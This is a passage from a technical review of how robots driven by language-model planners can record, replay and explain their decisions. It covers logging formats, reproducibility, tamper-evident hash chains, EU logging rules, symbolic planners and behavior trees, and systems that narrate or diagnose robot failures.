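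The trace provides better evidence about the governance layer's reasons than about the planner's. The layer logs why it intervened, and an investigator can compare that entry with the rule and the sensor readings. For the planner, the metadata can include an "intent class", a label for the type of goal, but it has no field for an explanation in words.

Qin and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, with an arm on a mobile base. The layer detected 61.3% of the rule violations that began while the robot was moving, and only 24.8% of those in which a person came too close, largely because most of the simulated settings were designed to ignore that signal. A trace without an alert is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The main experiments measure how well the layer blocks, detects and recovers from problems, not whether a person could reconstruct a decision from the trace.

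Many software companies already use formats from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, to record what their programs do. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation that can contain other spans. A span for a whole robot task could contain one for each call to the language model and one for each skill. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common field names for AI agents, including the agent's version, the temperature, and the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model reads and writes. It has separate fields for the model that the program requested and the model that responded, which in its examples are "gpt-4" and the more specific "gpt-4-0613".

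The fields for the prompt, the conversation and the list of available tools are optional, and the operator has to turn them on. With the default settings, an investigator could learn which model the robot used and how much text it generated, but not what the user wanted or what the planner wrote.

The conventions have no field for why an agent chose an action. The "finish reasons" field records why the model stopped generating text, such as reaching a length limit. But a message can include reasoning text that the provider returns, and OpenTelemetry's Python code has a separate message type for it. Greptime (2026), a database company's guide to the conventions, also lists an addition for reasoning tokens. A record could then show that o3 had generated thousands of hidden reasoning tokens without containing any of them.

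These conventions are still changing. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Wang lists a "plan" operation among the current spans, but points out that spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

| Format | Main strength | Reasons for the agent's decision |
|---|---|---|
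| Draft ethical black box | Sensor readings, movements and commands | Optional text next to a decision code |
| Session trace | Proposed and permitted actions, rules and interventions | Intent label and confidence score, but no text |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Model versions, settings, messages and tool calls | No dedicated field; reasoning text only if the provider returns it and the operator saves it |

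None of the three has a standard field for the age of each fact in a snapshot, so each would need additions to show the blind placement. A developer could use OpenTelemetry to record the model calls and a black box to record the movements, then link the two records with shared clocks and entry numbers.

### Running a decision again

Playing back a record shows the stored images, messages and movements in order, and doesn't require a language model. To rerun a decision, an investigator gives the planner the same prompt, snapshot and earlier messages, and checks whether it makes the same call.

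Ordinary software usually passes this test. Given the same saved object positions, a program that decides whether the multimeter is on the table will return the same answer. A language model may not, because it normally picks each token at random from a set of candidates. If the network gives candidate $i$ a score of $z_i$, the probability of picking it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

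where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the planner in the illustrative record had two candidates for its next call, "place" with a score of 2 and "perceive" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it would choose "place" 73% of the time and look at the table first 27% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the share for "place" would rise to 88%. A single rerun in which the robot looks first would not show that the record is wrong.

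A seed, the number that starts the random process, can make reruns more consistent, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Results can vary even without random choices, because a busy server processes many requests together, and differences in how it groups them can change rounding enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied candidates.

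Operators who rent a model also depend on the supplier to keep it available. Once OpenAI removes o3 from its API, operators won't be able to rerun Mobipick's planner there, even with a complete log of the model's inputs. A team that runs its own copy of a model can archive its weights and the surrounding software.

Rerunning the planner many times can still be informative while the model is available. If the planner looked at the table first in 95 of 100 reruns, the blind placement was a rare result of random sampling. If it went straight to "place" in 95 of them, the team has found a tendency it could try to fix by changing the prompt. The counts don't show why the tendency exists, and they cover only the planner, since nobody can exactly recreate the positions of the mug and the user or the lighting.

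### Detecting altered entries

After an accident, the company that holds the record may also be the one that could be liable. A hash chain makes later changes easier to detect. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before:

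$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and the bars mean that the software joins the two before applying the function $H$.

Suppose entry 4 of the illustrative record has the fingerprint 7c41, and entry 5 has the fingerprint e09b, which is calculated from entry 5's text and 7c41. (Real fingerprints are much longer.) After the accident, someone changes "last seen 10:02:40.3" in entry 4 to "last seen 10:05:29.0" so that the placement no longer looks blind. Entry 4 now produces a different fingerprint, say 1fd8. Recalculating entry 5's fingerprint with 1fd8 no longer gives e09b, and every later entry fails the same check.

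Someone who can edit the whole file could recalculate all the fingerprints in well under a second. The chain protects the record only if somebody else holds a recent fingerprint, so the robot should regularly send its latest one to an outside party, such as an insurer. Even then, the chain shows only that nobody has changed the earlier entries since the robot sent that fingerprint. It can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything.

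The draft ethical black box has weaker protection. Its checksum uses a non-cryptographic hash, which can reveal accidental damage but not a deliberate change, because a forger can calculate a new checksum. The draft also specifies a 64-bit hash but reserves only eight hexadecimal characters for it, which hold 32 bits. Each record's checksum is independent of the previous one, so deleting a whole record would leave the other checksums valid.

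### Storage and privacy

Text takes up very little space, but images take up a lot. Each camera image in the ethical black box draft's sample log is 307,200 bytes, so one image every ten seconds takes about 111 megabytes an hour. The draft stores images as hexadecimal text, which doubles this to 221 megabytes. Saving 30 images a second without hexadecimal encoding would take about 33 gigabytes an hour, although video compression would greatly reduce this.

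Developers can save space by storing each version of a long prompt once and referring to it by number. They can also delete detailed sensor data after a few minutes unless something unusual happens, such as an emergency stop or a failed skill. Deleting the data works poorly for mistakes that nobody notices at the time. If the mug had rolled under the table and the user had found it the next day, the images might already have been deleted.

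Privacy is harder to manage because the entries that best explain a decision are often the most personal. A household robot's record could contain conversations and images of faces or bedrooms. OpenTelemetry warns that stored messages are likely to contain sensitive information, so its conventions leave them out by default. Wang recommends that operators decide what to capture, how long to keep it and who may read it before turning on message storage.

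A hash chain can make deletion harder, since removing an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to keep images and audio in separate files and put only their hashes in the chain. The operator can then delete a recording of someone's living room and still show that the rest of the record is unchanged.

### What laws and standards require

Current rules mostly require records of events. A few also cover reasons, usually in a limited form.

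| Rule or standard | Events | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Yes | Data on safety-related decisions, for some machines |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Yes | Outside its stated scope |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Yes, depending on the level chosen | Explanations for users at higher levels |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | Yes | Causes from a fixed list |
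| UN Regulation 160 on event data recorders | Yes | No |

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems used in areas such as recruitment and some that serve as safety components in regulated products. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the system. A robot could comply with all three articles without recording the reasons for its decisions.

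These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the part of the Act that contains all three articles: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The 2028 date may not apply to robots, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case.

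The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply sooner, from 20 January 2027. Annex III requires machines to collect evidence of changes to safety-relevant software. A log of interventions and of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour", its manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the safety-related decision-making of software-based safety systems and keep that data for one year. Both records are meant to show the authorities, on request, that the machine complies.

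The one-year requirement comes closest to a legal duty to record reasons, but it is unclear how much it covers. It would probably cover software that stops an arm when a person approaches, but probably not a planner's choice between a screwdriver and a drill. It is also debatable whether a language model that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving. The regulation doesn't specify what the data must contain, so sensor readings and the resulting command might be enough.

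Another part of Annex III, on ergonomics, states that a machine with self-evolving behavior should, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". A robot that read its stated plan aloud might meet this requirement, but the passage does not require the manufacturer to store the explanation or check that it is faithful.

Two technical standards could fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, which became a draft international standard in 2025, covers common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. Designers choose which level to aim for. From level 3 upwards, users should be able to get an explanation of what the system has just done.

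For cars, UN Regulation 160 covers event data recorders, which save information such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. UN Regulation 157 requires a second kind of recorder in cars with automated lane keeping, so that investigators can establish whether the driver or the system was in control. This recorder stores the time of events such as activation, an emergency manoeuvre or a request for the driver to take over. For some events it also stores a cause, such as "system failure" or "driver not available" for a takeover request. If the car braked hard for a shadow, the recorder could show when the emergency manoeuvre began, but the regulation doesn't require it to store why the software treated the shadow as an obstacle.

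## Putting the decision into explicit plans and rules

Winfield's obstacle rule is stored with the reason for the action, and several older methods extend this idea to whole tasks. They represent the robot's facts, goals and options as explicit symbols, which ordinary software uses to choose an action. Because the stored plan or rule determines the choice, nobody has to ask a model to explain it afterwards.

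### A plan that contains its own reasons

A symbolic planner needs a list of facts that are true now, a goal, and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can do it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Engineers often write all this in PDDL, a standard planning language. If the state $s$ is a set of facts, the robot can do action $a$ when $\text{Pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the next state is

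$$s' = (s \setminus \text{Del}(a)) \cup \text{Add}(a)$$

where $\text{Add}(a)$ and $\text{Del}(a)$ are the facts that the action makes true and false. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a user who asks a robot to load used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table but first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, which looks odd. A simplified version with one cup shows how this can happen. The one-handed robot starts at the table with its hand empty and the dishwasher closed. Its only actions are move, open, pick and load, and the shortest plan has six steps.

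| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to dishwasher | Robot at table | Robot at dishwasher |
| 2 | Open dishwasher | Robot at dishwasher, hand empty | Dishwasher open |
| 3 | Move to table | Robot at dishwasher | Robot at table |
| 4 | Pick cup | Robot at table, cup on table, hand empty | Robot holding cup, hand not empty |
| 5 | Move to dishwasher | Robot at table | Robot at dishwasher |
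| 6 | Load cup | Robot at dishwasher, dishwasher open, robot holding cup | Cup in dishwasher, hand empty |

Why did the robot open the dishwasher? A common method, which the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes, follows the links from an action's effects to later preconditions until it reaches the goal:

$$\text{open} \rightarrow \text{dishwasher open} \rightarrow \text{load} \rightarrow \text{cup in dishwasher}$$

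In words, the robot opened the dishwasher because loading the cup requires an open dishwasher, and loading the cup achieves the goal. Anyone can check this answer by deleting step 2, which leaves step 6 without one of its preconditions.

The user may want to know why the robot didn't pick up the cup first. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, point out that "why did you do that?" often means "why did you do that instead of something else?" They answer by forcing the alternative and planning again. Here, picking up the cup first leads to a dead end, because opening the dishwasher requires an empty hand and the robot can empty its hand only by loading the cup into it. The answer is therefore that no plan starting with "pick" reaches the goal.

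In an example from Fox and colleagues, two rovers collect samples and images, and a user asks why Rover 0 took a rock sample. The answer that Rover 0 later transmits the rock data is true but unhelpful. When the researchers barred Rover 0 from taking the sample, the new plan lasted 63 time units instead of 53. Taking the rock sample was the only useful job Rover 0 could do, because it couldn't reach the soil site and didn't carry the right camera.

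These answers explain an action's role in the plan but not how the search found it. They also hold only within the model. Someone watching the dishwasher robot might object that it could have put the cup down on the counter. If engineers add a "put down" action to the model, a second six-step plan becomes possible: pick, move, put down, open, pick, load. The planner would then have two equally short plans, and the reason it chose one might be its tie-breaking rule.

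### Rules that run during the task

A behavior tree chooses actions while the robot works. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) explains that software regularly sends a signal, called a tick, from the root to the branches. Each leaf either checks a condition or carries out an action, and returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node runs its branches from left to right and stops when one fails or is still running. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is running. For the dishwasher, a fallback node could first check whether the door is open and run the "open" action only if the check fails. A log of the ticks would show which check led to which action.

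Love and colleagues' software answers "why A and not B?" with an intervention test on the decision program itself. It takes the saved state, changes one value at a time and recalculates what the tree would have done. If no single change produces B, it tries combinations. In one example, a robot ends a memory exercise because the user's frustration is 0.8, and it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below.

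In a simulated version of the exercise, the researchers changed one trait of the user at a time, and the robot behaved differently in 196 of 200 comparisons. The software included the changed trait among its reasons in all 196. Two language models that received the same log and a description of the tree named the trait in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Both models were fairly small, so stronger ones might do much better.

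The exact method also has problems. It returned almost ten explanations per question on average, and sometimes 37. It assumes that the tree and its surroundings contain no randomness, and people must specify which variables affect which. The user's frustration was a known number in the simulation, but a real robot would have to estimate it, and the tree couldn't be used to explain a bad estimate.

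Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents keep an explicit record of what they are committed to doing. Beliefs are the agent's facts about the world, desires are the states it aims for, and intentions are the desires it has adopted for action. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes the usual cycle: the agent updates its beliefs, generates possible desires, filters out those that are unrealistic and acts on the rest. Wang and colleagues write each plan in the agent's library as

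$$\pi = (\tau, \gamma, \beta)$$

where $\tau$ is the event that triggers the plan, $\gamma$ is the condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy, and $\beta$ is the list of steps. The explanation for an action is then the event, the beliefs that satisfied the condition and the larger intention that the action serves.

An exact record of a robot's decision can still explain it poorly. When Wang and colleagues surveyed 33 people, explanations that gave the key circumstances behind a surprising action scored 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.88 for long lists of the robot's beliefs and 1.59 for explanations that gave only its overall goal.

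### Symbolic checks on a language model

A symbolic planner needs the user's request translated into a formal goal. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write this goal in PDDL for Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. Vision software maps the objects nearby, and the symbolic planner looks for a complete plan. If it finds none, or if an action fails, GPT-4o proposes the next action and the planner checks its preconditions. If a precondition is false, the planner works out how to make it true. For example, if GPT-4o proposes placing a bag in a container while the bag is still on the floor, the planner can add a step to pick it up first.

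The combined system completed all ten real-world tasks. GPT-4o alone completed five, the symbolic planner alone completed three, and GPT-4o with only the precondition check completed seven. The results list one outcome per task for each version, so this comparison rests on very little data. Chance probably played a part, because GPT-4o alone completed all three tasks that GPT-4o with the check failed. The simulated results are stronger evidence. On 134 household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark, adding the symbolic components raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.9% to 98.5%.

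GPT-4o still chose 48.8% of the actions on Spot. Another 25% came from complete symbolic plans, and the remaining 26.2% were steps added to make preconditions true. The record shows, for instance, that a pickup was added because the robot had to hold the bag before placing it. But no symbolic plan or rule explains why GPT-4o proposed placing the bag.

The share of actions with an exact, explicit record also depends on the task. Complete symbolic plans supplied 77% of the actions in ALFWorld, but only 6% in 16 harder simulated tasks that needed more interpretation, such as "Cook an egg" for a robot with no "cook" action.

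### HARMONIC and the thermostat

HARMONIC takes these decisions away from the language model. *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a reasoning layer, OntoAgent, on top of behavior trees that control movement. OntoAgent uses a structured network of concepts, a library of scripts, a memory of past events and a model of the current situation. In the test scenario, a ship's mechanic reports that an engine is overheating. OntoAgent looks up possible causes and finds two, a blocked pipe and a broken thermostat, each with a value of 0.5 because the evidence favors neither.

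Daniel then asks for a new thermostat. Before moving, OntoAgent checks the script's preconditions, finds that some of the thermostat's features are missing from its stored facts, and asks Daniel for them. Anyone reading the log can trace that question to the missing facts. Even the question's wording comes from OntoAgent's own text generator.

The researchers then replaced OntoAgent with six language models in turn, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and left the rest of the robot unchanged. Each model had five trials using only its own knowledge and five in which it could also retrieve OntoAgent's procedures, written in plain English, for 60 trials in total.

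| Behavior | OntoAgent (reference) | Models, own knowledge | Models, with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started fetching before checking the part's features and location | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the part | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Chose the right search action | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

Oruganti and colleagues used OntoAgent's behavior as the standard for judging the models, so its perfect scores are not an independent result. They also tested only one scenario, which centered on abilities that OntoAgent was built to have. One scenario is too little evidence for their conclusion that the models' failures are architectural, especially since the procedures helped some models much more than others.

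Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the fetching procedure in 80% of the trials where it was available but never followed it. A log entry showing that a model opened the right instructions would therefore be poor evidence that it used them.

### Explicit labels around a language model's choices

*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) uses explicit structure very differently. Its belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, from the University of Utah, is software that answers research questions, with no robot involved. The agent's loop has seven phases: extract beliefs and a desire from the question, turn the desire into an intention, find or write a plan, carry out the steps, verify each step, check whether the goal is met, and periodically review the plan library.

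A language model writes the beliefs, the intention and the plans, and carries out the steps using web search and other tools. Ordinary software keeps the steps in the right order and checks their results. About 90% of the checks only look for a stored value with the expected name. For the rest, the model translates the check into a logic program or judges the result itself.

On 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the agent answered five correctly in a single pass (9.4%) and seven with three attempts (13.2%). People score about 95% on questions at this level. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and Lawton and colleagues mainly blame unreliable web searches and poor tool use, so the scores are weak evidence about BDI designs in general.

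The labels can guarantee little, as one failure shows. The agent had to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the distance to the Moon. Its plan called for a speed, and it searched for the speed of light. A check for whether a speed has been stored would accept that value. The record is useful for finding where the mistake entered, but not for explaining why the model looked up the speed of light. In this agent, "belief" and "intention" are headings for text that a language model wrote, so the entries under them are stated reasons, like the `reflect` entries in the DFKI system.

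### Measuring what the language model adds

In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) measured how much a language model contributes once other software handles the agent's beliefs, plans and confidence. They tested this on Collaborative Battleship, in which a player searches for hidden ships by firing at squares or asking questions, and some of the information that comes back is wrong. Each game had an 8-by-8 board, 40 shots and 15 questions. Each version of the agent played 18 boards three times, for 54 games.

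The simplest version tracks 500 possible ship layouts and fires at the square most likely to contain a ship. The second adds planning by previewing each shot or question and preferring those that would narrow down the layouts most. The third adds "reflection", a set of rules for changing strategy when confidence is low. In the fourth, a small language model running locally can write the strategy change instead of the rules.

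| Version | Turns that used the language model | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | 0% | 27 (50.0%) |
| With planning | 0% | 40 (74.1%) |
| With reflection installed but switched off | 0% | 31 (57.4%) |
| With reflection switched on | 0% | 30 (55.6%) |
| With language-model revision | 4.3% | 29 (53.7%) |

The software calculates its confidence from its own record of errors:

$$c_t = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{e}^{\,\text{pred}}_t + \bar{e}^{\,\text{cal}}_t\right)$$

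The two terms are running averages of the system's prediction error and its calibration error, which measures how far its probabilities are from what happens. The system can change strategy only if confidence has stayed below a threshold for at least two turns, enough turns have passed since the last change, and a preview shows an improvement. A reader can recalculate all of this from the log, which would be impossible if a model only wrote that it felt unsure.

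Planning made the largest difference, adding 13 wins. The 95% intervals for the first two versions overlap slightly (37.1 to 62.9% and 61.1 to 83.9%), although Jung and Son say they don't. A gap of 13 games is still unlikely to be chance. The drop from 40 wins to 31 is harder to interpret, because adding the reflection layer also changed the rules for asking questions. The language model made no detectable difference to wins, as the version that used it won only one game fewer than the version with rule-based reflection.

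GPT-5 mini won 77.8% of its Battleship games when it chose every move without any of these layers. The planning version won about as often, but it also produces a record that readers can check. Battleship suits explicit planning unusually well because the board is already a grid of symbols.

### Where the exact record stops

In a kitchen, a vision model usually has to produce the symbols. Suppose it reports that the dishwasher is open when it is closed. The planner then produces a three-step plan (pick, move, load), and the robot carries the cup to a closed door. If asked why it didn't open the dishwasher, the robot would answer that it was already open. This answer accurately reflects the plan but is false, and the cause of the error lies in the vision model's internal computation.

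Errors like this are realistic. In *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models, even the best models scored below 90% on household facts such as whether something is open, reachable or next to something else. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports 86.7% accuracy for facts about a scene with a Franka robot arm and 98.5% for a two-armed Kuka robot, and warns that one wrong fact can make planning fail. The Franka model had 11 possible facts. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 11 right at once would be

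$$0.867^{11} \approx 0.21$$

or about one in five. For the Kuka robot, with 13 facts, it would be about 82%. Newer results are better but uneven. On real images of toy blocks, *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports scores for relations between objects that range from 0.26 to a perfect 1.00, depending on the system. It calls the step of producing a formal goal the current bottleneck.

A mistranslated goal is especially awkward because every later explanation depends on it. If a user asks for "the cups" and the language model writes a goal with only one cup, each step will have a valid reason, but the robot will stop too early. The robot could show the user the goal before it moves, so the user could catch some of these mistakes.

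The robot tests avoided part of the translation problem. HARMONIC identified objects by printed markers, and Byrd and colleagues specified by hand which objects were containers and which the robot could pick up. Even so, symbols make perception errors easier to find. An investigator can compare the entry "dishwasher open" with the saved camera image and see that the vision software was wrong, but not why.

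Hand-built models also restrict what the robot can do. In one of the Spot tasks, a person agreed to hand over a bag only if the robot first brought a drink. No engineer had written a rule for that bargain, and the symbolic planner on its own failed the task. Gaps in the model can also make explanations incomplete. Love and colleagues show that if people leave out a link between two variables, the software may never list the real cause, and nothing in its answer reveals the omission.

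### The case for accepting the cost

Oruganti and colleagues reply that language models don't remove the work of writing down knowledge. Preparing the plain-English procedures for their experiment took about as much effort and expertise as building the equivalent knowledge for OntoAgent. They argue that if a team has to do that work anyway, it should get predictable behavior in return, since nobody can certify a robot whose failures have no known limits. This argument is good for a ship's engine room, where the procedures already exist and mistakes are dangerous, but weaker for a household robot, whose owners may ask for almost anything.

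Byrd and colleagues argue that engineers can model part of the robot's world symbolically and leave the rest to the language model, so "one loses nothing" by adding the symbolic part. This is a little optimistic, because a wrong precondition could block a good action, and readers could mistake a partly exact record for a fully exact one. Still, a partial model seems the most practical choice for many robots if the log records which component chose each action.

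Better language models will probably weaken the argument that explicit planning is needed for good performance, as GPT-5 mini's results in Battleship suggest. They do much less to weaken the argument that it is needed for accurate records of why a robot acted, because a model that chooses well can still give an unfaithful reason. Engineers could write explicit rules for the few actions that might hurt someone, such as moving an arm near a person, and let the language model choose between the screwdriver and the drill. The log would then contain the exact reason whenever a rule stopped the arm, but only the model's stated reason for its choice of tool.

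## From records to answers an operator can use

An operator who finds a mug on the floor wants to know, in a sentence or two, why the robot knocked it off the table. A log won't provide that, even if it separates exact rules from a language model's stated reasons, because it may contain thousands of entries. Software has to select the relevant entries and put them into words, and it can lose or distort correct information from the log in the process.

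### Selecting events and summarising them

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turns a robot's sensor data into a summary with several levels, from what the sensors detected at each moment up to the result of each subgoal. A language model starts at the top level and checks whether each subgoal succeeded. If one failed, the model receives the more detailed history before that point and explains what went wrong. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, the model looks for the mistake in the plan. A planner then uses the explanation to correct the failure and finish the task.

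A year later, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, described RONAR, which narrates a robot's work while it happens. They tested it on Stretch, a one-armed mobile robot, doing four household tasks such as putting a dirty cup in the sink. RONAR first lines up the camera, joint and planner data in frames 0.2 seconds apart. An average run has 1,018 frames, or about three and a half minutes. It then picks out "key events". A frame becomes a key event if the task planner has just changed state, or if enough movement has built up since the last key event, at frame $c$:

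$$\sum_{k=c}^{i}\ \sum_{a}\left(\mathcal{N}(\lambda_k^a)+\mathcal{N}(x_k^a)\right) > 80$$

Here $a$ covers the position and rotation of the base, the camera and the arm. For each of these, $\lambda$ is how much the camera image shifted and $x$ is how far the part moved. The function $\mathcal{N}$ compares each value with its average for the task, and only above-average values count.

For each key event, RONAR writes three summaries. One lists nearby objects and their positions, one describes the robot's joints, and one gives the current subgoal and the results of earlier ones. The joint summary uses both numbers and plain language, so an arm at 19.23% of its full extension is also described as "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much." A language model then combines the summaries into a narration. It also receives its earlier narrations so that it doesn't repeat itself. Users can choose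 alerts only, a short account without numbers, or full technical detail.

Frame selection often misses the moment of failure. At the threshold of 80, RONAR kept about 30 frames per run, but it kept a frame within 1.5 seconds of the failure in only 62% of cases. Keeping only the frames where the planner changed state would have captured 57% with 12 frames. Lowering the threshold to 5 raised the figure to 74%, but left 251 frames to summarise. When the moment is missed, a later frame may still show the cup on the floor, but the explanation of how it got there becomes a guess.

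Summarising still helped. RONAR explained failures around 11% better than a language model that received the raw sensor data, and it had a similar lead over REFLECT. The comparison with REFLECT is a little unfair, because REFLECT normally uses sound and Stretch has no microphone.

### Finding the cause in robot logs

More recent systems use stronger models and try to distinguish bad plans from bad movements. To do this, *Guardian* (2025) creates artificial failures by altering plans, for example by swapping the object or the order of steps, and movements in successful simulated runs. Real recordings are harder to alter because image-editing models still produce physically unreliable pictures. One workaround is to keep the real images and change the instruction, so that the robot appears to have done the wrong task. This can teach a model to recognise the wrong object, but it probably teaches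 little about a slipping gripper.

Models fine-tuned to explain failures can also do worse than a general-purpose model. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) tested the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro on RoboFail, the collection of failed kitchen tasks from the REFLECT project. On real-world recordings, Gemini explained failures better than two fine-tuned models, which coped less well with unfamiliar settings and sometimes invented causes.

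Robots can also misdiagnose their own failures. In an example from *Skeptic* (2026), a robot's hand stopped short of a bowl and closed in the air, and the AI agent controlling it concluded that nobody could grasp the bowl. When given an event log, the agent could see that a surface had stopped the hand on its way down. It tried again from a clear direction and completed the task. Across the benchmark, adding the log alone raised success from 70.1% to 80.8%. With the system's other main change already in place, the log raised success from 81.3% to 86.9%, and more than half of that gain came from recording where objects ended up as well as what each action did. These figures measure task success, so they are only indirect evidence that the agent's diagnoses were right.

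Error messages alone would miss many failures. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) classified the objects that robot programs had failed to handle correctly. An error message determined the category for only 36% of them. For 47%, the program ran to the end and only a check of the final result revealed the problem. A narrator that reads "program finished" in these cases could easily report success. In the remaining cases, the program ran out of steps, stopped itself or failed in some other way.

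The right repair depends on the stage at which a failure began. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) recommends recording causes in broad groups, including data or interface problems and problems during movement. If a model correctly predicts how an object should move but the gripper slips, retraining the model on object motion is unlikely to help.

### "Why", "why not" and "what next"

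Suppose a user asks the robot in the blind-placement example, "Why did you put the multimeter there?" Software can assemble an answer from the record, which contains the planner's stated plan and everything in its input. However, the stated reason may not reflect what actually produced the plan.

"Why didn't you look at the table first?" is harder to answer, because a log has no entry for a call the planner never made. A symbolic planner can test the alternative by planning again. For a language model, engineers would have to rerun the decision with different inputs, such as a snapshot that marks the table as last seen three minutes ago, and count how often the planner then looks at the table first.

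How a robot can answer "What will you do next?" depends on whether a plan exists. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (Argenziano, Umili et al., 2025), from a group at Sapienza University of Rome, describes a question-answering system for a grape-harvesting robot that has a plan. A symbolic planner computes the whole policy in advance, including what to do if grapes turn out to be ripe or unripe. When a user asks a question, GPT-4o receives it along with the policy and the planning files and writes an answer.

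Argenziano and colleagues tested questions about what the robot was doing, what it had done so far and what it would do next. They wrote six questions for each of these scenarios and ran 30 trials per scenario. In each trial, software picked one of the six at random and asked it at some point during the plan. A second copy of GPT-4o then turned the answer into a set of facts, $\hat{f}$, which software compared with the facts that were true in the plan at time $t$, $f_t$:

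$$S_t = \frac{|\hat{f} \cap f_t|}{|\hat{f}|} \qquad C_t = \frac{|\hat{f} \cap f_t|}{|f_t|}$$

Soundness, $S_t$, is the share of stated facts that are true. Completeness, $C_t$, is the share of true facts that the answer includes. Suppose four facts are true, and the robot correctly answers that it is in line 1 and the grapes are ripe. Soundness is then 1 and completeness is 0.5. If the robot also wrongly adds that its box is full, soundness falls to 0.67 and completeness stays the same. For the past and future, the score is an average over all earlier or later states.

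| Question | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing now? | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| What did you do so far? | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| What are you going to do next? | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Low completeness isn't necessarily bad, since operators don't need to hear every fact about a vineyard. The drop in soundness for answers about the future is more worrying, and answers became less accurate for states further from the present. The metric may account for part of this. If the robot correctly answers that it will go to line 2 and then line 3, the comparison treats both as facts about every later state. The robot can't be in both lines at once, so the correct answer is scored as partly wrong.

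The scores also depend on the second copy of GPT-4o reading each answer correctly. They cover only facts about the state, so an answer could score perfectly and still give a false reason for an action. They also don't measure whether the robot was pursuing the right goal. In a separate test, the system's best version turned 88% of general task descriptions into the correct formal goal. For the other 12%, an accurate answer would describe a plan that the user hadn't asked for.

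An accurate answer may still be useless to the person who receives it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had people write a robot's requests for help in an online game, then gave the same requests to helpers with different information. Some helpers, for example, could see the names of the robot's parts and others could not. Across 240 participants, including the writers, helpers with the extra information succeeded 76.2% of the time and those without it 47.9%. Helpers without it did better when a request described a part's shape or color than when it only named the part. In a separate study of requests written by language models, 70 helpers succeeded 73.9% of the time with the extra information and 57.5% without it. A narration that mentions "joint_lift" has the same problem for an operator who doesn't know which part that is.

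### When a second model explains the log

When a language model other than the planner writes the explanation, it can misread a record that is entirely correct.

In the blind placement, the log records that the snapshot listed table 2 as clear and that a camera last confirmed this almost three minutes earlier. If the operator asks whether the table was clear when the robot put the multimeter down, a model that overlooks the time of the camera's confirmation could wrongly answer yes, even though every entry in the log is right. If the model also reads the user's comment about the mug, it might write that the robot had seen the mug and misjudged the distance, which is a familiar kind of accident but has no support in the log.

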